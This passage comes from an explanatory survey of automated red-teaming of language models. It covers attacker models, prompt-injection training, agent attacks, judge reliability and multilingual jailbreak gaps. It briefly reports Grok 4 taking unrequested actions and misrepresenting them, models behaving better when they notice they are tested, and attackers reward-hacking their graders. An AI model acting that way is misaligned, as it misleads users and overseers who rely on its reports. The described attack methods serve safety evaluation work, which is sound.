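An attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning nearly always succeeds, but its attacks have almost no variety, as was also the case in 2022. Adding generated goals and a reward for difference lowers the success rate by ten percentage points and makes the attacks about seven times as varied. The figure for the novelty reward is the least certain because its success rate varied enormously between training runs.

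These success rates come from the moderation classifier, which detects only whether a reply is unsafe in general. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether replies met the attacker's assigned goal, success fell to 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on several. The attackers had largely learned to elicit anything the classifier would flag, regardless of the goal. The researchers warn of this risk, known as reward hacking, in which an attacker can score well by exploiting the grader without finding a weakness in the target.

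### The systems of 2025 and 2026

Many recent methods rework one forbidden request until the target stops refusing. This tests how strong a safeguard is, but not which harms it fails to cover. Other methods continue to look for varied attacks. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps many prompts in each cell of the grid instead of one, and in one comparison it collected 10,418 different prompts, while the original method collected 100. The agent in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) devises its own attack methods. Used alone, these succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 75% for a library of human-developed methods.

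Two systems search specifically for toxic replies. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) starts from one prompt, has a language model rephrase it, and continues from the versions that draw more toxic replies. Shelar and Desell (2025), in *ToxSearch*, evolve a population of prompts, sometimes combining two of them. When they tried the best prompts from one Llama model on other models, toxicity mostly fell by about half. Samvelyan and colleagues had seen a similar average drop, though it varied widely between pairs of models. Their prompts for Llama 3 worked 82% of the time on Mistral, which has weaker safeguards, while prompts for Mistral worked 1% of the time on Llama 2. A developer therefore learns little from attacks that someone else found on a model with weaker safeguards.

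Attackers that hold a conversation succeed more often than those that ask one question. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), attackers had up to five rounds to obtain harmful financial information. For nearly every model, the success rate rose with each round from the second to the fifth, and the replies became more harmful. Some models that had seemed fairly safe in the early rounds did much worse in later ones.

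Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a tool in which an auditor model tests a target model over a long exchange, playing the user and any software the target can operate. A person writes a short description of a situation, the auditor acts it out, and judge models score the transcript. The January 2026 version had 181 such descriptions. Anthropic ran each with two different auditors, which gave 362 transcripts per target, and had three judges score every transcript. Petri tests for conduct such as deceiving the user or helping with misuse, more than for toxic language. In several transcripts, xAI's Grok 4 took actions nobody had asked for and misrepresented them when questioned. Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

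Other attackers target agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email or a calendar. A harmful act may take several steps that each look harmless. *X-AgentRed* (2026) maps 914 tools and 29,367 links between them. It picks a tool that could do damage and works backwards through the map to find a sequence of steps that leads to it. Then it writes a scenario around that sequence and adapts its messages to the agent's responses. *T-MAP* (2026) applies Rainbow Teaming's evolutionary approach to such sequences.

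OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that the company trained with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page. It trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and still finishing their task. This discourages repetition because an attack stops earning rewards once the defenders learn to resist it. Gopher, by contrast, never learned to handle the question about invisibility, so the attacker could keep earning rewards by asking it.

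GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of situations it had not trained on, while human testers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. GPT-5.6 Sol was trained against this attacker, however, and a different one may do better. The results also do not carry over to toxicity. The attacker gets a reliable reward because it is easy to check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, but there is no such check for whether a reply is insulting.

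### People and attacker models compared

The largest direct comparison also comes from security. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,674 users of a website where people try to trick language models into, for example, revealing protected information. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. On some puzzles that called for a creative idea, successful manual users were about five times faster. But users chose their own method, and those able to write an attack program may have been better at the puzzles anyway. The researchers also identified automation partly by the number of attempts, so the gap in success rates may partly reflect persistence.

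Automation is cheaper per question. At Anthropic's rate for crowdworkers, the 500,000 zero-shot questions would have cost $750,000. But people still have to read the replies that the classifier flags and write the attacker's instructions, which Feffer and colleagues showed strongly affect what the attacker finds. The attacker may also refuse the task. Feffer and colleagues had to switch off their attacker's step-by-step reasoning because the model refused when it was on.

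Attacks written by people and by models complement each other in coverage. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most likely to make one of the chatbot's replies offensive, and 37 of them never appeared in Facebook's human-written dataset. Of the human attackers' opening questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% for zero-shot generation and at most 19% for reinforcement learning. Someone who reads only the human attacks could easily conclude that a chatbot is safe with polite users. However, variety scores can overstate how much a model's attacks differ. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks with seemingly high scores looked much the same to a human reader.

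Automated conversations, unlike those with people who chat for their own reasons, can also be unrealistic enough for the target to notice. Capable models sometimes remark that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic added a classifier to Petri that sends implausible messages back for rewriting, and revised the descriptions of the situations. These changes reduced such remarks by a median of 47% in Claude models. They also made the temptations in some scenarios so subtle that several targets missed them, so the test no longer measured what it was meant to.

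Attacker models are weakest in cultural knowledge. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a biased attacker will write fewer questions about some groups and topics, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to make up for this. The extra questions only help if the classifier recognises the harm. Theirs was trained on Facebook's American labels, so it would probably give a low score to a caste joke about a surname, however often the attacker elicited one. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the attacker gets a low reward for such jokes and learns to avoid the subject. The same happens in any language the classifier handles poorly.

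Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA offer a partial solution by training an attacker model that can pursue goals it was not trained on and that needs no existing safety classifier. A tester could ask it to look for insults about caste, for example, but would need to know already that such insults exist.

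## When does an attack count as a success?

Attacker models learn to draw out whatever their judge flags, whether or not it is harmful. The judge also produces the figure that most red-teaming papers report, the attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a single harmful behaviour as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y).

The attacker sends N prompts to the target model to elicit a harmful behaviour y. The model's reply to prompt xᵢ is f(xᵢ), and the judge c returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate is the share of replies scored 1, so if 20 of 400 replies show the behaviour, the rate is 5%.

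Testers make many choices before they can use this formula, and small ones can change the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of the replies could shift the success rate by up to 30% when success was judged by searching the replies for refusal phrases. Earlier papers had used at least nine different set-ups, which made their results nearly impossible to compare.

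### Four kinds of judge

The simplest way to judge an attack is to have a program search the model's reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and count the attack as a success if it finds none. This takes almost no computation, but it detects refusals rather than harm. It therefore counts a joke or a string of nonsense as a success, and a harmful reply that opens with an apology as a failure.

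A classifier trained on labelled examples can recognise harm that contains no telltale phrase. It works best on the kinds of harm in those examples, so a classifier trained on insults may miss a politely worded recipe for poison.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions. These can be a single line asking for a harm rating from 1 to 5 or a long set of rules. Researchers can adapt the judge to a new kind of harm by rewriting the instructions. If it gives scores, they have to choose the cutoff at which a reply counts as harmful.

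Human raters can take context into account, but they are slow and expensive, and they often lack the knowledge to tell whether a reply is dangerous or even true.

### Eight judges, the same replies

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see how they decided what was harmful. Trained classifiers were the most common judges, used in 39 papers, followed by language models in 35, lists of refusal phrases in 14 and people in 13. Some papers used more than one. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judge model, and 23 gave none.

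The researchers then tested how much the choice of judge matters by giving eight judges the same replies. They used 520 harmful requests, two older open-weight models from Meta (Llama 2 and Llama 3) and two attacks, one that altered the input and one that altered the model. The first author labelled all 1,040 replies to the input attack without seeing the judges' verdicts. For serious requests, such as those about weapons, a reply counted as harmful if it accepted the request and gave steps, even if the steps would not work. A reply that agreed to explain bomb-making but then gave a recipe for sauce did not count. For less serious requests, such as those for fake news, the text had to be capable of causing harm, which ruled out obvious jokes.

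The table shows the success rate of the input attack according to each judge. The last column, kappa, measures agreement with the human labels, where 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
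| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation, a classifier | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scores from 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

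The human labels show little difference between the two models. A paper that used the HarmBench classifier could have reported that Llama 2 was weaker, though that gap is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A paper that used OpenAI Moderation would have reported that Llama 2 was stronger.

Both results arise because the judges misclassify certain kinds of reply. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful replies, 14 of them to requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's replies. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. OpenAI Moderation receives only the reply, so it can flag a refusal because it mentions a bomb.

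All eight judges agreed that 918 of the replies were harmless and 10 were harmful. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that humans had labeled harmful.

Some disagreements between judges are differences of opinion rather than mistakes. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 once wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it as violent, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues separate the question of whether the model did what the request asked from the question of whether its reply could hurt anyone, which judges tend to mix.

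The success rate also depends on the cutoff. With the judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%. Counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. The cutoff made little difference with the judge that scored from 0 to 10, because most of its scores were near 0 or 10.

The researchers also tried a toxicity classifier but left it out of the comparison. It flagged three of the 1,040 replies, none of which were among the 48 harmful ones. Most of the harmful replies gave dangerous instructions in inoffensive language. Red teams need different judges for toxicity and for dangerous help.

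The human labels in this experiment are one person's judgments under one written rule, and all the requests were in English. Another person using a different rule might have ranked the judges differently.

### What kappa measures

When harmful replies are rare, simple agreement with human labels is a poor measure of how well a judge detects them. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 960 of the 1,040 replies (92.3%), but a judge that labelled every reply harmless would have agreed on 95.4%.

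Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they each flagged their usual share of replies but picked them at random. Human raters labeled 4.6% of the replies harmful, and OpenAI Moderation flagged 5.6%. At those rates, both would flag the same reply 0.3% of the time and both would pass it 90.1% of the time, so chance agreement is about 90.3% after rounding. Observed agreement was 92.3%, which gives a kappa of (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903), or about 0.21, compared with 0 for the judge that passes everything.

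### People disagree as well

Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among three or more raters, corrected for chance. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic used it to compare each attacker's own rating with those of three reviewers who read the transcript. Kappa was only 0.32 on the full scale from 0 to 4, and rose to 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no, counting 3 and 4 as a success. It was 0.55 among the reviewers alone, so part of the disagreement was between the people who wrote the attacks and those who read them.

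Agreement between raters also depends on the question they are asked. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone and whether the tweets offended them personally. Pairs of workers agreed at similar rates on the two questions (76% and 74%), but kappa was 0.48 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

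We can hardly expect an automated judge to agree with people much better than they agree with each other. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give in to pressure from users, two people labelled the same 30 items and had a kappa of 0.40. Both also had a kappa of between 0.41 and 0.47 with a language-model judge on those items. Most disagreements were about replies in which the model had partly given in. A low kappa can therefore mean that the replies are ambiguous, which rewriting the judge's instructions won't fix.

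Even so, some automated judges do badly where people mostly agree. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 22% of them harmful. Four other judges, tested on a selection of these replies that was half harmful and half harmless, were right only slightly more than half the time. This was a hard test, because one judge had already flagged every reply and most plain refusals were missing. The judges would do better on an ordinary mixture of replies.

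False alarms favour attackers who make many attempts, since the judge will eventually mark a harmless reply as harmful. One method in the same study could make up to 10,000 attempts at a single request. It appeared to be the most successful attack against one model, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

Using several judges helps only to a limited extent. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) took the majority vote of seven judges whose Fleiss's kappa was about 0.23, with agreement between pairs ranging from 0.03 to 0.67. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which the judges were nearly unanimous but wrong.

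*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports better results. Its main judge, Llama Guard 3, had a kappa of 0.90 with the consensus of two people on 97 replies, and three other judges scored between 0.74 and 0.94. Llama Guard 3 also did fairly well in Wan and colleagues' comparison, but it was one of the four judges that came close to chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Its accuracy evidently depends on the replies it judges, so a red team needs to check its judge on a sample of replies from its own tests.

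### Harmless speech that classifiers flag

Some classifier errors mainly affect particular groups of speakers. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on a widely used collection of labelled tweets. It flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white Americans. Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African-American English.

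The classifier had learned this from people. In 42.5% of their ratings, crowdworkers judged that a tweet in African-American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% among workers who were told the tweet's dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. The 46% may understate the problem, since it covers only tweets that the original labellers had judged inoffensive.

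*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes later research on why labellers differ, which found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The bias has persisted in newer tools. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a popular open toxicity model scored text in African-American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in standard American English.

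A red team with such a classifier would count some friendly replies as successful attacks. If developers then trained the chatbot on these results, it would learn to avoid the dialect. Judges make further errors outside English, where they can also mistake a confused reply for a safe one.

Perspective API was still in service at the start of December 2026, its last month. According to its notice, it handled usage requests only until February and will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers, 61 of which had used Perspective API to evaluate language models. They have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare future classifiers with it.

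The obvious replacements have some of the same faults. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that researchers use human labels where possible, or use open-weight classifiers and report their exact version and settings.

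### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming papers often compare attack success rates that measure different things, like a doctor comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. They set two conditions for a fair comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the tests must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). To meet the first condition, researchers need to state what counts as success, which harmful requests they care about and what the attacker is allowed to do.

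The number of tries is where conceptual coherence most visibly breaks down. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own attack and 31% for a rival. The rival got one reply per request. The new attack got 392 replies, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, its chance of working at least once in 392 tries is

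1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

An attacker with enough tries may not need a clever method. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unchanged, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its word choice very random. At least one try worked for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods on the same model, the best had reached 88%, although with a slightly different judge. The unchanged requests had succeeded 31% of the time when sent only once.

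Companies' own reports can be unclear about what they count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2. It lists four of 328 prompts as leading to a harmful reply, but the model answered each prompt five times. The report doesn't give enough information to work out what share of the 1,640 replies was harmful, which matters because users receive individual replies.

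The choice of prompts can make an attack success rate invalid. The 160 requests came from a test set meant to cover violations of AI companies' rules, yet one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Answers to the acceptable requests raise the attack success rate even though they don't violate the policy.

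It can also fail because of the judge. If α is the true share of harmful replies, the rate that a judge reports is, on average,

reported rate = (share of harmful replies caught) × α + (share of harmless replies flagged) × (1 − α).

Suppose two models each give harmful replies half the time. On the first model's replies, the judge flags 76% of the harmful ones and 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second's, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, and the models are equally safe, but the second looks clearly worse. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

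When harm is rare, false alarms can make up most of the reported rate. If 1% of replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones, the reported rate is nearly 6%.

These problems matter most when the gap between two attacks' success rates is small. All eight judges in Wan and colleagues' study scored the attack that altered the model higher than the one that altered the input, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge. The two conditions also do not apply to every use of red-teaming, because a single confirmed harmful reply shows that a model can fail in that way, whatever the success rate.

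### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, and testers draw prompts at random. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent tries is 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 tries this is 37%, so the testers have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. For 3,000 tries, the chance of seeing no failure is about 5%.

If testers see no failures in 3,000 random tries, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the upper limit after n tries without a failure is roughly 3/n. Even a 0.1% failure rate, if it applied to each conversation, would mean about a thousand failures a day for a chatbot with a million daily conversations.

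Many safety tests are too small to rule out such rates. Kaur calculates that a perfect result on 520 prompts, the number Wan and colleagues used, shows only that the rate is below 0.57%. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect result on it would show that the rate is below 0.14%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts.

Even these figures assume that each prompt is an independent test, but many test sets consist of variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within a group are slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical), 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones.

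A red team's attempts are even less like random draws. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out one trial in Kaur's terms, not a hundred. That trial can still be informative if the team knows how often its method breaks unsafe models and how often it breaks safe ones. Suppose the method breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the method instead breaks 85% of safe models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate the 90%, a team has to try its method on a model that it knows to be unsafe. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report the result of this test.

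Attack success rates don't measure how often users will get harmful replies, because red-team prompts are not a random sample of what people ask. They may overstate the frequency, since few users try so hard to get a harmful reply. They may also understate it, since a model that fails only in Swahili could pass 3,000 English prompts and still give Swahili-speaking users harmful replies every day.

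## How much less safe are models in languages other than English?

Most models tested give harmful replies more often in at least some other languages than in English. The gap ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the model, the language and the kind of request, and some models are less safe in English. Part of a gap can also come from the test, because the model may not have understood the request, the translation may have changed its meaning, or the judge may rate replies in some languages inaccurately.

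### The first measurements

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that developers use for pretraining. High-resource languages had more than 1% of the text, medium-resource languages had 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages had less. In a pilot, they used Google Translate to translate 15 harmful English requests into 30 languages and sent them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The share of unsafe replies rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones.

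For the main test, they built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests, 300 of them from the attacks Anthropic collected in 2022. Native speakers translated the set into nine languages, three from each group. The table shows the share of unsafe replies.

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

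Requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to get an unsafe reply as those in high-resource languages. In Bengali, which has more than 200 million speakers, ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 28.25% of requests. The comparison with English is less reliable because the English rates are based on only two unsafe replies from ChatGPT and three from GPT-4.

The size of the gap also depends on whether one measures it as a ratio or a difference. On the plain requests, GPT-4's rate rose from 0.95% in English to an average of 5.96% in the other nine languages, which is six times as high but 5 percentage points more. The researchers then put the same English instruction, written to disable safeguards, in front of every request. The rates rose to 28.25% in English and 40.71% in the other languages, so the difference grew to 12 points while the ratio fell to 1.4.

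An attacker can also try one language after another. GPT-4 gave an unsafe reply in at least one language to 27.30% of the plain requests. That is how often someone with a translation program could get an unsafe reply, while the 5.96% is closer to the rate for a person who asks in one language.

Yong, Menghini and Bach reported a far larger gap in the same year. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages raised the rate at which they got past the model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The rates for high- and medium-resource languages were much lower.

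These two studies counted answers to harmful requests, whereas *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) measured toxic language, extending the method of RealToxicityPrompts to 17 languages. The researchers collected 25,000 text openings per language, mostly from real web pages, had 62 models continue a sample of them, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average toxicity score was 0.197 in the languages with the most text, 0.207 in the middle group and 0.216 in those with the least. This increase is much smaller than the one Deng and colleagues found, but the test covered only languages that Perspective supports, which leaves out Swahili, Javanese and Bengali.

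The multilingual models were all highly toxic in Hindi and Czech. Toxicity in Hindi may be even higher than measured, because Perspective has given low scores to some abusive Hindi. The smallest of these models looked the least toxic, perhaps only because its continuations were short, averaging 96 characters compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The joint test by government institutes

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere ran on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They tested the models in English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override the model's instructions, although some languages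 got only part of it. Each institute had people label the replies in its own languages. A reply counted as acceptable if it was both safe and relevant.

Most languages scored slightly below English, and all scored within about 10 to 15% of it. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which.

A gap of that size in acceptable replies can mean a much larger relative increase in unacceptable ones. If 90% of replies are acceptable in English and 78% in another language, the share of acceptable replies is 13% lower in the other language, but the share of unacceptable replies is more than twice as high, 22% compared with 10%.

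Safety also varied widely between kinds of harm, which the averages don't show. Both models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of them handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages, scoring 8 points below the best language in one case and 14 in the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of language.

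Neither developer lists Cantonese as a supported language, but the annotators found no real gap between it and English on the privacy and copyright prompts. A model was as likely to fail only in English as only in Cantonese. The results come from a single run per language, with few annotators, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Longer conversations

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) describes MM-ART, an automated method from Amazon that tests whole conversations. A person or a model writes an opening message in English, a program translates it into the test language, and the target model replies. The program translates the reply back into English, and an attacker model uses that translation to write the next message. This continues for five turns. A conversation counts as a successful attack if the judge, Claude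 3.5 Sonnet, finds at least one of the target's replies unsafe.

Singhania and colleagues report up to 195% more failures in other languages than in standard English tests. That figure compares a single English question with a five-turn conversation in Japanese, so it reflects both the change of language and the longer conversation. The table shows the two effects separately, using averages for the four larger of the six target models.

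| Language | After one turn | After five turns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

Attacks succeeded 62% more often in Japanese than in English after one turn, and 72% more often after five. The effects of language and conversation length roughly multiply. Switching from English to Japanese raises the one-turn success rate by a factor of 1.62, and continuing to five turns in English raises it by a factor of 1.7. Multiplying these gives about 2.8, while the observed increase from one turn in English to five turns in Japanese is a factor of 2.95.

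Averaged over all six models, the success rate after five turns was 41% in English, 45% in Spanish, 48% in French, 53% in German, 59% in Arabic, 66% in Hindi and 71% in Japanese. The web has far more text in Japanese than in Hindi, so the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation.

On the first turn, Spanish, French and German hardly differed from English, and the gap opened only as the conversation went on. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of how models treat requests that would shift power, reports a similar finding by Marx and Dunaiski (2026): language had a significant effect on harmful output in conversations but not in single requests. A test that asks one question at a time, like MultiJail, may therefore understate the gap in longer conversations.

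Individual models show different patterns from the averages. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the six in English, at 27%, but reached 65% in Japanese. Meta does not officially support Japanese, but the model will still converse in it. Mistral Large 2 did slightly better in Spanish (38%) than in English (40%).

The choice of judge changes all these figures. When Singhania and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 instead of Claude, attack success rates were four to five times lower, because Llama Guard missed many replies that the researchers considered unsafe. With either judge, models failed more often in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese than in the languages with a Latin alphabet, so the existence of this gap is better established than its size.

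### Hate speech in Singapore

In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) tested six models on hate speech in English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, Singapore's everyday variety of English, which mixes in words and grammar from other local languages. In one task from their test set, SGToxicGuard, the model replies to a hateful remark, and in another it turns a hateful statement into an engaging social media post. Two of the models, SEA-LION and SeaLLM, had extra training for Southeast Asian languages.

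Most models replied to hateful remarks without adding to them. GPT-4o mini's replies were hateful at most 0.37% of the time in any language, and the worst result was SeaLLM's 14.64% in Tamil. The models did much worse on the second task. The table shows how often each model produced a hateful post when given no examples to imitate.

| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
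| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 36.3% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5% | 32.2% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 45.0% |
| SeaLLM v3 | 9.4% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 39.0% | 36.5% |
| SEA-LION v2 | 10.2% | 17.6% | 23.3% | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 57.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2% | 54.3% | 75.3% | 69.6% | 57.0% |

Every model was less safe in each of the other languages than in English. The safeguards weakened sharply even in Singlish, which is close enough to English that the models must have understood much of it. The regional models were not reliably safer than the others, even in the languages they had been adapted to.

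In the first task, SEA-LION gave hateful replies at almost the same rate in Chinese (0.9%) and English (0.3%) when the prompt contained no examples. When the researchers added two hateful replies to the prompt as examples, the rate rose to 61.5% in Chinese but only 8.8% in English.

The exact figures warrant some caution. GPT-4o mini was both a tested model and the judge, so it graded its own posts. The tests also differed by language, ranging from 1,581 statements in Malay to 2,563 in English.

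### Models that do worse in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent the MultiJail prompts to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most models at several levels of randomness in word choice, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 3,150 prompts ten times, for 1.9 million replies in total.

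In 22 of the 61 configurations, the failure rate was higher in English than in any other language. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Different settings of one model behave much alike, so the 22 results are far from independent. Counted by model, English had the highest failure rate in six of 16.

Grok's replies were unsafe 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. Most of that gap came from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which failed 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek also reversed the expected pattern of models being less safe outside English, but this matters less because it failed on only about 3% of prompts overall. The GPT models often followed the pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

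A failure rate alone cannot show whether the model, the prompt or the language is to blame. Zhang and colleagues therefore borrowed item response theory from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate, from one set of exam results, both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the students are models, the questions are prompts, and a correct answer is a safe reply. The chance of a safe reply is

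σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ turns any number into a probability, for example 0 into 50% and 2 into 88%. The first inner bracket describes the model: θ is its general robustness, and δ is how much that changes in the language at hand. The second describes the difficulty of replying safely. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is what the language adds for all prompts and models, and τ is any further difficulty of this particular prompt in this language. The factor α is larger for prompts that separate robust models from weak ones more sharply.

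If a model has a robustness of 2, a prompt has a difficulty of 0 and α is 1, the model replies safely in English 88% of the time. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt and another 0.5 to this one, the difference between robustness and difficulty falls to 1 and the chance of a safe reply falls to 73%.

The method can tell these quantities apart because they leave different patterns in the results:

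- A model that fails on many prompts in every language has low robustness.
- A prompt that defeats most models in every language is difficult in itself.
- If all models do worse in Javanese across most prompts, the language is difficult.
- If only one model does worse there, that model has a weakness in Javanese.
- If a single prompt causes trouble for all models in Swahili but not elsewhere, the trouble lies in that combination of prompt and language.

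Several combinations of values could still fit the same results. To settle on one, the researchers set all the language terms to zero for English and used 40 prompts that behaved similarly in every language as a common reference. They also kept τ near zero unless the data clearly required otherwise.

The analysis attributed Grok's high failure rate in English to the model itself, not to harder English prompts. It also found a disadvantage for low-resource languages that the totals had hidden. Of the prompts outside the yardstick, 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than the prompt and the language would predict, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest of these effects more often involved concrete subjects, such as theft and weapons, than discrimination. However, Hu and colleagues found large gaps for hateful posts, perhaps because their models had to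 rewrite hateful text and not just answer a question.

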